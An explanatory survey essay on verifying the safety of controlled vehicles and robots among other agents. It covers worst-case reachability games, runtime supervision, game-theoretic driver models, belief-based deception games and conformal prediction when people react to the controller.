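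In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead of the controlled car and begins to brake. The verifier has to show that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds. One verifier, CORA, proved this in about three seconds. The proof covers a range of starting positions and speeds, but it assumes that the lead driver gives a constant braking command of 2 m/s². It doesn't cover a lead driver who brakes harder, speeds up before braking, or responds to how close the controlled car is.

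Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a version of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Once a second, neural networks advise the pilot to climb, to descend or to do neither. The intruding aircraft flies a constant path, and only the pilot who receives the advice has any choice, usually among three accelerations that comply with it.

For tools that can't handle every choice the pilot might make, the organisers allow two simplified pilots. One always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. If the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that the system is safe with the first pilot and finds a violation with the second. Even though the pilot is on the controller's side, a small amount of freedom in his choices is enough to change the result. At 19.5 feet per second the system is safe with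 both pilots, but this doesn't prove it safe for every pilot, since always moving closer may not be the most dangerous plan over ten steps.

The competition's results are therefore good evidence that the tools can verify a network in a closed loop, but not that the network is safe among other agents. The tools can handle bounded disturbances, and another benchmark includes a tiny one. Sasaki and colleagues could give the lead driver a range of braking commands in a future round, which would make the reachable sets larger and the proofs harder.

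### Supervising a network instead of verifying it

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and check each of its actions before carrying it out. *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes an architecture for this called Safe-visor. Engineers compute a fallback controller, the safety advisor, in advance by solving a game against the worst-case opponent. A supervisor program then checks each action the network proposes and either accepts it or uses the advisor's action instead.

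To solve the game, Zhong and colleagues divide the continuous states and actions into cells and allow a margin for the difference between this simplified game and the real system. At each step, the supervisor rejects the network's action if the simplified game could no longer track the real system closely enough. Otherwise, it estimates the probability that the whole run will meet the safety requirement if it accepts the action and the advisor takes over from the next step. It accepts the action only if this estimate is at least the required probability.

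The estimate multiplies a lower bound on the probability of having stayed safe so far by the worst-case probability of staying safe from now on. Risks the network took earlier therefore lower the estimate later, which prevents the network from taking a small risk at every step until the total becomes large.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the system meets its requirement with at least the chosen probability, however the opponent acts. The proof holds for any network. Engineers can retrain the network without collecting new data on how other agents respond to it, because the game already allows for every response within the limits.

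A test of Safe-visor used a drone that had to follow a ground vehicle. The vehicle was the opponent and could accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² along each of two axes, compared with 2.5 m/s² for the drone. Along each axis, the drone had to stay within half a metre of the vehicle for a minute with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The requirement for the north axis also limited how quickly the drone could drift away after coming close.

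| Test | Safe without Safe-visor | Safe with Safe-visor | Network's actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, east axis | 100% | 100% | 92.75% |
| Simulation, north axis | 100% | 100% | 92.40% |
| Real drone, east axis | 0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Real drone, north axis | 0% | 100% | 8% |

On the real drone, the network alone violated the requirement every time, probably because its training simulator left out disturbances that affect a real drone. Safe-visor prevented this by rejecting more than 90 per cent of the network's actions, so the safety advisor was in effect flying the drone. The result is a success for safety, but it shows very little about how well a neural controller can work under supervision.

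The simulation better shows how much the worst-case assumption restricts the network. The network never broke the requirement there, but the supervisor still rejected more than 7 per cent of its actions because the vehicle could have done something worse than follow its fixed clover-leaf path. Zhong and colleagues say that it is hard to design a hostile strategy for the vehicle, so the experiments didn't test the guarantee against the kind of opponent it was designed for. The guarantee holds without such a test if the acceleration limits and the noise model are correct, but the network's failure on the real drone shows how easily a model can be wrong.

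### The cost of more state variables

Solving the drone's game took 1.2 hours for the east axis and 5.2 hours for the north axis, although each has only two state variables, relative position and relative velocity. Such methods store a value for every cell of a grid, so the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the cell-by-cell checks described earlier. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021), it also grows exponentially with the number of action variables. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three state variables interactively, while problems with four or five were slow but feasible.

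Each additional agent adds its own variables, which greatly increases the computation needed. The map for two aircraft has three state variables and 715,473 grid points. A third aircraft would add three more variables, and at the same resolution the map would need about 500 billion points. Ding and colleagues suggest using the map for each pair of aircraft and dealing with the most dangerous pairs first. This takes much less computation, but the guarantee then covers only pairs. A turn that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another, and two opponents can trap an aircraft that could have escaped either one alone.

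A neural network can also approximate φ without a grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trained a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at randomly sampled states and times, and used it for games with nine and ten state variables. A grid with a hundred points per variable would need 10^18 points for the nine-variable game. Training only makes the error small on average at the sampled points, however. The network can still be wrong near the edge of the doomed set, where accuracy matters most, so its output is not a proof.

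A verifier can recover part of the guarantee by testing. If the controller derived from the network never fails in 3,000 simulated games from random starting states, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that it fails from at most 0.1 per cent of such states. This is much weaker than the guarantee from solving the game exactly, because it allows for some bad starting states. It also depends on the simulated opponent, which may miss the best attack if its tactics come from the same inaccurate network.

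To recover the full guarantee, the verifier would have to prove bounds on the network's error over the whole state space, for example cell by cell, as Badings and colleagues do for certificates. This would require much of the computation that the network was supposed to avoid. A learned solution is probably most useful as a source of candidate controllers or certificates for another method to check.

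### When no action is safe

Worst-case proofs can rule out ordinary driving. Suppose two cars approach each other on a two-lane road with no hard shoulder, each travelling at 25 m/s, and would normally pass with 1.5 metres between them. If the oncoming driver swerves, accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², he crosses that gap in 0.87 seconds, during which the cars come 43 metres closer together. So when they are 50 metres apart, he can still force a crash by waiting a moment and then swerving. If the ego car braked hard, it would travel only about three metres less in that time.

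The ego car's state is doomed in the sense of Mitchell and colleagues, but people drive through such states every day. A controller that avoided them all could never use the road. Even parking wouldn't make the car safe, since another driver could run into it.

Pedestrians cause the same problem within a couple of seconds. Suppose people stand at random positions in a square, with an average of one person per ten square metres, and each can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction. After one second, the places someone could have reached cover about half of the square. After two seconds they cover 94 per cent, which leaves almost nowhere to go for a robot that has to avoid them all.

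Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the robot's planning program finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions aren't enough to solve this, even though they would shrink the area that each person is predicted to reach. Even with exact predictions of where each person would walk, there might be no gap wide enough for the robot if those predictions ignored its presence. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that plans without accounting for this will wait for a gap that never appears.

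The freezing can get worse as people learn how the robot behaves. If pedestrians discover that a robotaxi always stops, as in the earlier example, they will step out more often. The worst-case safety proof remains valid because it already allowed for pedestrians stepping out, but the car makes less and less progress. A worst-case game can show this in advance if it requires the car to reach a target as well as stay safe, because the guaranteed reach-avoid probability will then be close to zero.

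Defenders of the worst-case approach can reply that the opponent in these examples has too much freedom. If the proof assumes that oncoming drivers stay in their lane, a collision is no longer unavoidable from the state at 50 metres. In the car-following example, limiting the lead car's braking to 2 m/s² instead of 6 reduced the necessary gap by two-thirds. However, each limit becomes a conduct assumption, and I see no way to make the proof cover anyone who breaks it. Still, limits such as "stays in lane" are easy to state and to check against recordings, and traffic rules already contain many of them.

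Engineers can also treat some dangerous events as noise. A driver who swerves because of a heart attack isn't reacting to the ego car, so a small fixed probability models the swerve quite well. But if a driver swerves out of anger at the ego car, the swerve must still be modeled as one of the opponent's actions. This approach works only if the verifier can tell the two kinds of swerve apart in the data, which will often be difficult.

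Supervision is another way to make the worst-case assumption less restrictive, because the worst case matters only when the system is close to danger. In the simulated drone tests, the network kept control more than 90 per cent of the time. The aircraft policy of Ding and colleagues similarly lets the pilot fly straight until the other aircraft comes near. In a dense crowd, though, the robot is close to danger nearly all the time, so a supervisor would keep overriding the network.

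Some of the pessimism comes from the mathematics and has little to do with how dangerous people are. Mitchell and colleagues note that their method allows an unknown constant, such as a vehicle's mass, to change from moment to moment. Ding and colleagues suggest studying games in which the opponent doesn't see the controller's action, but a controller generally has to randomise its actions to benefit.

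Worst-case games therefore suit encounters with few agents, plenty of space and tight physical limits, such as two aircraft in open sky. They don't help in the corridor, because a hostile person can always block the robot, so the only safe choice is to stay out. To prove that the robot can get past, a verifier has to assume something about how people choose their actions.

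## Modelling how the other agent chooses

Most people who meet a robot in a corridor just want to get past it. A verifier can build this into the model by giving the other agent a rule for choosing actions and a payoff, which is a number that measures how good each outcome is for that agent. The analysis can then allow manoeuvres that a worst-case proof rules out, such as merging into a gap that another driver has to open, but it depends on the payoffs and the rule being right.

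### A crossing game

A car and a pedestrian arrive at a crossing at the same moment. Each can pass or yield, and neither sees the other's choice in time. The table lists the car's payoff first, then the pedestrian's.

| | Pedestrian passes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Car yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has three: the car passes and the pedestrian yields, the pedestrian passes and the car yields, or both choose at random. Let q be the probability that the car passes. The pedestrian then expects −10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 12q from passing and 1 − q from yielding. She chooses at random only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/11. By symmetry, she also passes with probability 1/11, so both pass in 1 encounter in 121, or 0.8 per cent.

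A verifier who recorded such encounters would see pedestrians pass one time in eleven. That frequency would no longer hold if engineers installed a controller that always yields and pedestrians found out. Passing would then be worth 2 to a pedestrian and yielding only 1, so she would always pass. Nobody would get hurt, but the car would have to wait whenever it met a pedestrian.

A controller that nearly always yields is more dangerous. Suppose it passes in 5 per cent of encounters, perhaps because it sometimes fails to detect the pedestrian. A verifier who assumes that the pedestrian still passes 1/11 of the time multiplies 1/20 by 1/11 and gets a collision risk of about 0.45 per cent, roughly half the old figure. But 5 per cent is less than 1/11, so a pedestrian who knows the car's rate always passes. The true risk is therefore 5 per cent, about six times the old figure, even though the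 car passes less often than before.

In 2018, the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued that pedestrians hold back partly because a human driver might not stop. If they know that a cautious automated car will stop, they can step out with impunity, and the car becomes a slow way to cross a busy city. The argument assumes that pedestrians know the car's policy and care about little besides the payoffs. The pedestrian survey described earlier counts against it so far.

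Even if everyone knows the payoffs, the verifier has to know which equilibrium people play. If a car follows the equilibrium in which cars go first and a pedestrian follows the one in which pedestrians go first, they will collide every time, although neither is mistaken about the payoffs.

The random equilibrium may also predict behaviour poorly. If the pedestrian loses 100 instead of 10 in a crash, the car's equilibrium probability of passing falls to 1/101, but hers stays at 1/11, because her probability only has to make the car indifferent. Real pedestrians would probably become more careful.

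### Planning as the leader

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and chooses the best response. The leader's commitment determines which equilibrium they play. For example, if the car visibly commits to passing, the pedestrian's best response is to yield.

Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan used this idea in 2016 to plan the movements of automated cars. Let u be the car's plan for the next few seconds and d the other driver's. The planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

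- d*(u) is the plan d that maximises the driver's total payoff, given u.
- u* is the plan u that maximises the car's total payoff if the driver responds with d*(u).

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that edges into the next lane to make a driver yield, or backs up at a junction to encourage a driver to go first.

In reality, each driver reacts to the other continuously, but *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) adopts the leader–follower order as a simplification to avoid an infinite regress. The planner still has to solve the driver's problem for each plan it considers, and *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists these nested optimisations as a drawback.

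If the driver doesn't respond as the model predicts, the plan isn't guaranteed to be safe. In the crossing game, for example, a car that commits to passing hits every pedestrian who hasn't noticed it.

Sagheb and colleagues tested how long the predicted response lasts. Their simulated car earned points for slowing the human driver down, and the driver earned points for making progress. Each participant met the car 12 times on a motorway, 12 at a junction and 12 at a roundabout. All had to pass a test of the rules, and the ten who drove in person also practised first, so that later changes would not just reflect better driving. The 45 online participants, who picked their moves from a menu, yielded less often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded anyway. The in-person drivers also let the car slow them down less.

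The model of the driver was therefore roughly right at first but became wrong through use. This is a serious problem for verification, because a short trial would have confirmed the model.

Sagheb and colleagues suggest making the car less predictable. One of their proposals keeps people unsure whether the car is trying to avoid a collision at all. This may get the car through traffic, but it would make a proof that relies on people understanding the car much harder to defend. In a later experiment with 20 people and 30 encounters per setting, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) found that adding random noise to the car's actions did not preserve its influence on people, but a more elaborate method did.

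*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated encounters at a simulated T-junction. If neither the automated car nor the human driver yields, the automated car makes an emergency stop. Safety then depends on the brakes working in time, and the game only affects who goes first. This seems much better than relying on the game for safety.

### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always choose their best option. The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). When β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Engineers usually estimate the payoffs by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the payoffs that best explain recorded behaviour.

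The table applies the model to a pedestrian in the crossing game who knows the car's policy.

| β | She passes if the car always yields | She passes if the car always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.034% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0045% |

The last column is also the collision risk of a car that always passes. If engineers have logs only from a car that always yields, they have to infer this risk from the middle column, where an error between 69% and 73% changes the inferred risk more than sevenfold. The model gives a probability for every action, including foolish ones, but the smallest probabilities, which are the ones a safety proof depends on, come almost entirely from the assumed exponential formula.

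### Traffic made of reasoning drivers

In a level-k model, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering how others will react. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. The model doesn't require anyone to move first or to agree on an equilibrium. Experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond level 2.

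If the level-0 rule in the crossing game is to pass, a level-1 player yields and a level-2 player passes. Two level-1 players both wait, and two level-2 players collide because each expects the other to yield.

*Game Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2017) describes a motorway simulator built from level-k drivers. The level-0 driver stays in lane and brakes for the car in front. Li and colleagues trained the level-1 and level-2 drivers by reinforcement learning, each in traffic of drivers one level below. They object that the driver in the 2016 Stackelberg model must know the car's plan in advance, whereas all the drivers in their simulator choose at the same time.

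They then tested two controllers that aren't neural networks. One plans as a Stackelberg leader. The other searches through pairs of actions, assuming that everyone else keeps their speed and lane. A violation meant that another vehicle entered the safety zone around the tested car, a box 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, but didn't necessarily mean a crash. Neither controller had any violations in level-0 traffic. Both had many in traffic with 10 per cent level-0, 60 per cent level-1 and 30 per cent level-2 drivers. The search-based controller had one in 31.8 per cent of 200-second runs with 20 cars, and tuning two of its parameters for safety reduced this only to 27.5 per cent. Violations often occurred when the tested car and another car moved into the same space at the same moment. These results show that testing among unresponsive drivers can make a controller look much safer than it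 is.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to junctions without traffic lights in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*. Their level-0 driver treats all other vehicles as stationary and pushes ahead, so level-1 drivers are cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive. They tested a simple controller that gives way to any conflicting vehicle within a set distance. They ran it 2,000 times at each distance, with 15 other vehicles, and used a score that combined collisions, deadlocks and speed.

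| Distance at which the car gives way | Among cautious drivers | Among aggressive or mixed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | good | poor, with many collisions |
| 7.5 to 11 m | worst | worst |
| 11.5 to 13 m | good | good |
| more than 13 m | many deadlocks | many deadlocks |

Engineers who tested only among cautious drivers could easily have chosen 7 metres. But a longer distance wasn't always safer. With the distance set to 14 metres, the car once stopped inside a roundabout for a distant vehicle, and an aggressive driver who expected the car to keep going ran into it.

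These simulators are good at finding such failures, but the rates they produce are test results, not guarantees. There is little evidence that the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Li and colleagues show two lane changes in which their drivers made the same decision as a recorded driver. Tian, Li and colleagues reproduce two recorded encounters and compare average speeds at one type of junction, using 56 recordings. The choice of level-0 rule also matters a great deal, since level-0 drivers are the most careful in one simulator and aggressive in the other.

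The simulated drivers react to how the tested car moves, but their policies stay fixed when engineers retune its controller. If the new controller always yields, for example, the drivers can't learn to exploit that. The simulators therefore include reactive disturbances but omit much of the policy-dependent behaviour.

### Equilibria for aircraft with neural networks

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that calculate the probability of an event by exploring every reachable state of a model. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2023) describes how researchers have extended them from solving zero-sum games to finding equilibria. Because a game can have several equilibria, these programs often look for one with the highest social welfare, which is the sum of all players' expected payoffs. In the crossing game, this excludes the random equilibrium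 but leaves the other two tied, each with a total of 2.

A correlated equilibrium can break the tie with a shared signal. Suppose a traffic light shows green to either the car or the pedestrian, with equal probability, and red to the other. Whoever sees red does better to wait, because the other is about to pass, and whoever sees green does better to go. Each earns 1 on average, and they never collide. Correlated equilibria also usually take less computation to find. But the result depends on everyone seeing the signal and expecting others to obey it, and an unmarked crossing has no such signal.

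*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) computes both kinds of equilibrium for agents that perceive the world through neural networks. Its program starts from one initial state and works out every possible future for a fixed number of steps, running the networks when it needs their output. It doesn't have to simplify the networks, but its results apply only to that initial state.

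Choosing the best equilibrium separately at each step can lead to an arbitrarily bad total. In a parking example with a six-step limit, this procedure sent one car to collect a bonus and left it with too little time to park. An algorithm designed to address this goes back and improves several steps together, and with it both cars parked.

Their aircraft example uses VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system from the verification competition, but here both aircraft carry it and both pilots have a choice. Each pilot also has a level of trust in the system, which tends to rise when the pilot follows its advice and fall when the pilot doesn't. If both pilots want to move apart, two aircraft that start 50 feet apart in height are 123 feet apart after three seconds, or 199 feet after four if they have that long. Yan and colleagues find that aircraft reach a safe separation sooner under such equilibria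 than under zero-sum strategies.

This is expected, because the second pilot in the zero-sum game is trying to prevent the separation. The equilibrium better predicts what two competent pilots who want to live will do, but it only ensures that neither gains by deviating alone. Of the two, only the zero-sum value limits the harm to one pilot if the other deviates.

The equilibrium can also reveal problems that would not appear in a model where pilots always follow the advice. When Yan and colleagues included fuel and trust in the payoffs, one pilot's best strategy in a four-second encounter was to ignore the advice at one point, which saved fuel. But the method is still far from covering a whole flight. The largest four-second model had 36,639 states and took 25 minutes to build.

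### Predictions that widen when people surprise the model

Any model of people will sometimes be wrong, so a robot can check its model as it goes. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by using β to measure how well the model currently predicts a person, rather than how rational she is. The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these by Bayes' rule whenever she moves. High values gain weight when she moves as predicted, which narrows the forecast, and low values gain weight when she doesn't, which spreads it out in all directions.

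They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying around them. In some of the walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance from them and reached its goal sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people headed for a goal the drone didn't know about, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β reached its goal several seconds sooner.

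The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone, so it detects bad predictions without modelling the reaction that may have caused them. It also approximates the collision probability for a whole flight as the highest probability at any single moment, although the risks at different moments can add up. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it. Their "safety certificate" is therefore weaker than those in earlier sections.

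Updating can be very fast. Suppose a car that always passes meets the noisily rational pedestrian, and its software assigns a probability of 99 per cent to β = 1 and 1 per cent to β = 0.1. The forecast probability that she steps out is then about 0.3 per cent per encounter. After she steps out once, the probability of β = 0.1 rises to 98 per cent, and the forecast for the next encounter rises to 26 per cent. But this correction comes only after she has stepped in front of a car that isn't stopping.

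*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines a model of the other driver's reaction with the worst-case game. The software estimates whether the other driver is acting as a Stackelberg leader or follower, and how well either description fits. It discards any of the other driver's manoeuvres with a probability below 0.001 and solves the Hamilton–Jacobi game against the range of actions in those that remain. If neither description fits, nearly every manoeuvre remains, and the unsafe set grows back towards its full worst-case size. A safety controller takes over whenever the car reaches the edge of that set.

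The table gives the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller was in charge.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, adaptive set | Motorway, full worst case | Motorway, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the ego car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

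None of these runs ended in a collision, but there were only 20 for each entry, so a collision rate of up to about 14 per cent would be compatible with the data. Both parts of the method matter. Without the check on how well the model fits, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of runs. With the check but a model of drivers who ignore the ego car, the safety controller intervened about as often as with the full worst case, even though the simulated driver was cooperating.

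They also applied the method to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive set flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full set did, but people still often drove in ways it would have forbidden.

Widening the forecast works only if it happens early enough. The distracted driver in these tests held constant controls throughout, which gave the software time to detect the behaviour. A driver who cooperates until the last moment is harder to handle. In the earlier car-following example with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the ego car needs a gap of about 2.1 metres if the lead car brakes at no more than 2 m/s², and 6.25 metres if it can brake at 6 m/s². If the software assumes the lower limit and lets the gap shrink to 3 metres, and the lead car then brakes at 6 m/s², the software can return to the worst-case assumption immediately, but no action will prevent the crash.

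### A game over positions and beliefs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) deal with this problem in *Deception Game* by including the robot's future learning in the safety game. The state is now a pair (x, b), where x holds the physical positions and speeds and b the probabilities that the robot assigns to different types of opponent. Each type can take a known set of actions. If W(x, b) measures how safe a state is, the central step of the calculation is

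max over u, min over d in S(b), of W(x', b')

where x' and b' are the next physical state and the next belief. The set S(b) contains every action open to any type whose probability in b is at least a threshold ε. An opponent can therefore do something surprising only after the robot has begun to take that type seriously. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis, and it is the conduct assumption on which their proof depends.

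Within this limit, the opponent may deceive the robot. In one simulation, a car didn't know whether the person crossing the road was on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. The Segway could travel at up to 8 m/s, but only down the road in the overhead view. A pedestrian could move up or down the road at up to 2 m/s. The person kept alternating between the two kinds of movement to hide which one they were. The car then steered left, which drew the person up the road, where a Segway couldn't go. This showed the car that the person was on foot, so it turned right and passed safely in front.

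Hu and colleagues first solved a small version of this problem accurately on a grid and ran 1,000 trials with ε = 0.2. They then let the opponent violate the inference hypothesis by acting like types whose probability was as low as 0.05. A failure means hitting the person or leaving the road.

| Car's policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time, hypothesis holds |
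|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Leaves out currently unlikely types | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

When the hypothesis holds, the Deception Game policy is as safe as guarding against every type and takes about a quarter less time. If the hypothesis is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, though the policy still has slightly fewer failures than the other two that rely on beliefs.

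A more realistic version has 18 state variables, too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues approximated the solution by reinforcement learning, which they acknowledge removes the theoretical guarantee. Against an opponent trained to cause a crash, the Deception Game policy failed in 5.7 per cent of trials when the hypothesis held and 36.4 per cent when it didn't. The policy that guards against every type failed in 22.3 per cent of trials when the hypothesis held and 8.1 per cent when it didn't, and it rarely finished within the ten-second limit. Some of its failures probably come from the approximation, since the same kind of policy never failed when solved on a grid. Against a simulated person who was just walking somewhere, the Deception Game policy failed in 0.5 per cent of trials.

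### What the extra room costs

These methods give a robot more room to act by leaving out behaviour that a worst-case proof covers, which can keep the robot from freezing. But they are both less conservative than such a proof and equally safe only while people behave as modelled.

The total probability of failure is at most the probability of failing while the assumption holds, plus the probability that an opponent breaks it. In the small Deception Game, the proof makes the first term zero. If one opponent in a hundred breaks the assumption in the way that Hu and colleagues simulated, the car fails in about one crossing in 3,000, rising to about one in 300 if one opponent in ten does.

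The model cannot provide that frequency. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the robot's inferences on a large dataset, but this has the same weakness as sizing an ambiguity set from old logs. A verifier therefore has to measure how people behave around the new controller, using data that the controller has influenced.

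## Statistical guarantees when the data depend on the controller

A company can set a safety margin for a new controller by deploying it cautiously and recording how people behave around it. The usual statistical tool for this is conformal prediction, which needs no model of how people choose and gives a guarantee from a finite number of recordings. But a new margin changes how the controller drives, and people who react to its driving will no longer behave as they did in the recordings.

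### A margin from ranked errors

Suppose a program predicts a pedestrian's path for the next five seconds. After each encounter, engineers record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment, which statisticians call a nonconformity score. If they have 19 scores and a twentieth encounter happens under the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the first 19.

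If that 18th score is 0.7 metres, a tube of radius 0.7 metres around the next predicted path will contain her whole actual path with 90 per cent probability. This probability is called the coverage. A car that keeps clear of the tube avoids her with at least that probability.

With N scores and a permitted miss rate α, the tube's radius is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) derives this clearly. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any predictor, since a bad predictor only makes the tube wider. It assumes that the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that they would have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

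The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 encounters that engineers might have recorded. About 8 per cent of such sets give a radius with coverage below 80 per cent. Engineers therefore often want a stronger guarantee, for example 95 per cent confidence that the coverage from their own recordings is at least 90 per cent. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get this by choosing a higher rank. From 1,000 encounters they take the 939th smallest score, whereas the basic rule would take the 901st.

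### The margin changes the data

Suppose the pedestrian steps aside when a car comes close. The narrower the tube a car plans with, the closer it passes and the further she swerves from her predicted path. Let the radius that covers 90 per cent of encounters be 1.2 − 0.5r metres when the car plans with a radius of r metres. The engineers start with a cautious radius of 2 metres and, after each round of encounters, switch to the radius that covers 90 per cent of the latest recordings.

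| Round | Radius the car uses | Radius it needs | Coverage of at least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 m | 0.20 m | yes |
| 2 | 0.20 m | 1.10 m | no |
| 3 | 1.10 m | 0.65 m | yes |
| 4 | 0.65 m | 0.88 m | no |
| 5 | 0.88 m | 0.76 m | yes |

The radius approaches 0.8 metres, where the radius in use equals the radius needed. Until then, the guarantee fails in every second round, although the engineers apply conformal prediction correctly each time. Recording more encounters per round would not prevent this. If people reacted twice as strongly, so that the radius needed was 1.6 − r, a radius that started at 1 metre would alternate between 1 and 0.6 metres forever.

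In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a general theory of such feedback loops, which they called performative prediction. For example, a bank's lending rule affects who gets credit and therefore who later defaults, and the bank then uses those defaults to revise the rule. Each predictor f produces its own distribution of data, D(f), and is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for D(f). The 0.8-metre radius is stable in roughly this sense, since recalibrating would leave it unchanged. The performative reinforcement learning described earlier applies the same idea to policies, and *Performative Risk Control* (2025) applies it to the calibration of deployed models.

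### Paying in advance for a change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe, including those before the radius settles. They do this by limiting how far people's behaviour can move when the car's plan changes. Let u and u' be an old and a new plan, each a sequence of control inputs, and let y and y' be the paths that the same pedestrian would take around each of them, with the same intentions ν. They assume that the laws of motion are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. It follows that

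largest distance between y and y' ≤ β × largest difference between u and u'

for some constant β. A second constant, L_U, limits how much the planner changes the car's plan per metre of change in the radius. Their product κ = β·L_U then limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per metre of change in the radius.

Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest recordings call for. The next radius r' has to cover q plus any movement that the change itself causes:

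r' ≥ q + κ|r' − r|

If q is at most r, the smallest solution is

r' = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With κ = 0.2, r = 2 and q = 1, this gives r' = 1.17 metres. The radius falls by 0.83 metres, so the pedestrian's path can move by at most 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 metres, which is the amount by which r' exceeds q. In the table's example, κ is 0.5, and the rule reduces the radius from 2 metres directly to the stable value of 0.8 metres.

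If q is greater than r, the radius has to grow to at least (q − κr)/(1 − κ). With r = 1 and q = 1.5, this minimum is 1.63 metres for κ = 0.2 but 6 metres for κ = 0.9. The method requires κ to be below 1, because otherwise each metre added to the radius could move people by another metre or more, and there is no solution.

The next controller is then safe with probability at least 1 − α, with the chosen confidence in the recordings, provided the planner can find a path that avoids the wider tube. This guarantee also requires the first radius to be safe, which engineers have to establish by some other method. It covers only open-loop plans, in which the car fixes all its control inputs before the encounter and doesn't brake if the pedestrian does something unexpected.

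The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.2 this factor is 0.5, so the distance at least halves. For κ = 0.6 it is 3, so the bound doesn't show that the radius settles, though it still may. Safety within each round doesn't depend on whether the radius settles.

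The confidence level also applies to each round separately. At 95 per cent per round, the chance that at least one of twenty independent sets of recordings is misleading could be as high as 64 per cent. This is easy to fix. With 1,000 encounters per round, using the 955th smallest score instead of the 939th gives 95 per cent confidence in all twenty rounds together.

### Leaving the tube and hitting the car

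Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 encounters per round and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the program that predicts her path. With the correction, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

They compared this with two methods that never update their calibration. One calibrates on pedestrians who don't react to the car, and the other keeps its estimate from the first round. Both ended up with a radius of about 0.54 metres and tube coverage near zero, so the pedestrian left the tube in almost every encounter. Coverage also fell close to zero in the early rounds when the calibration was updated each round without the correction, but it recovered once the radius had stabilised.

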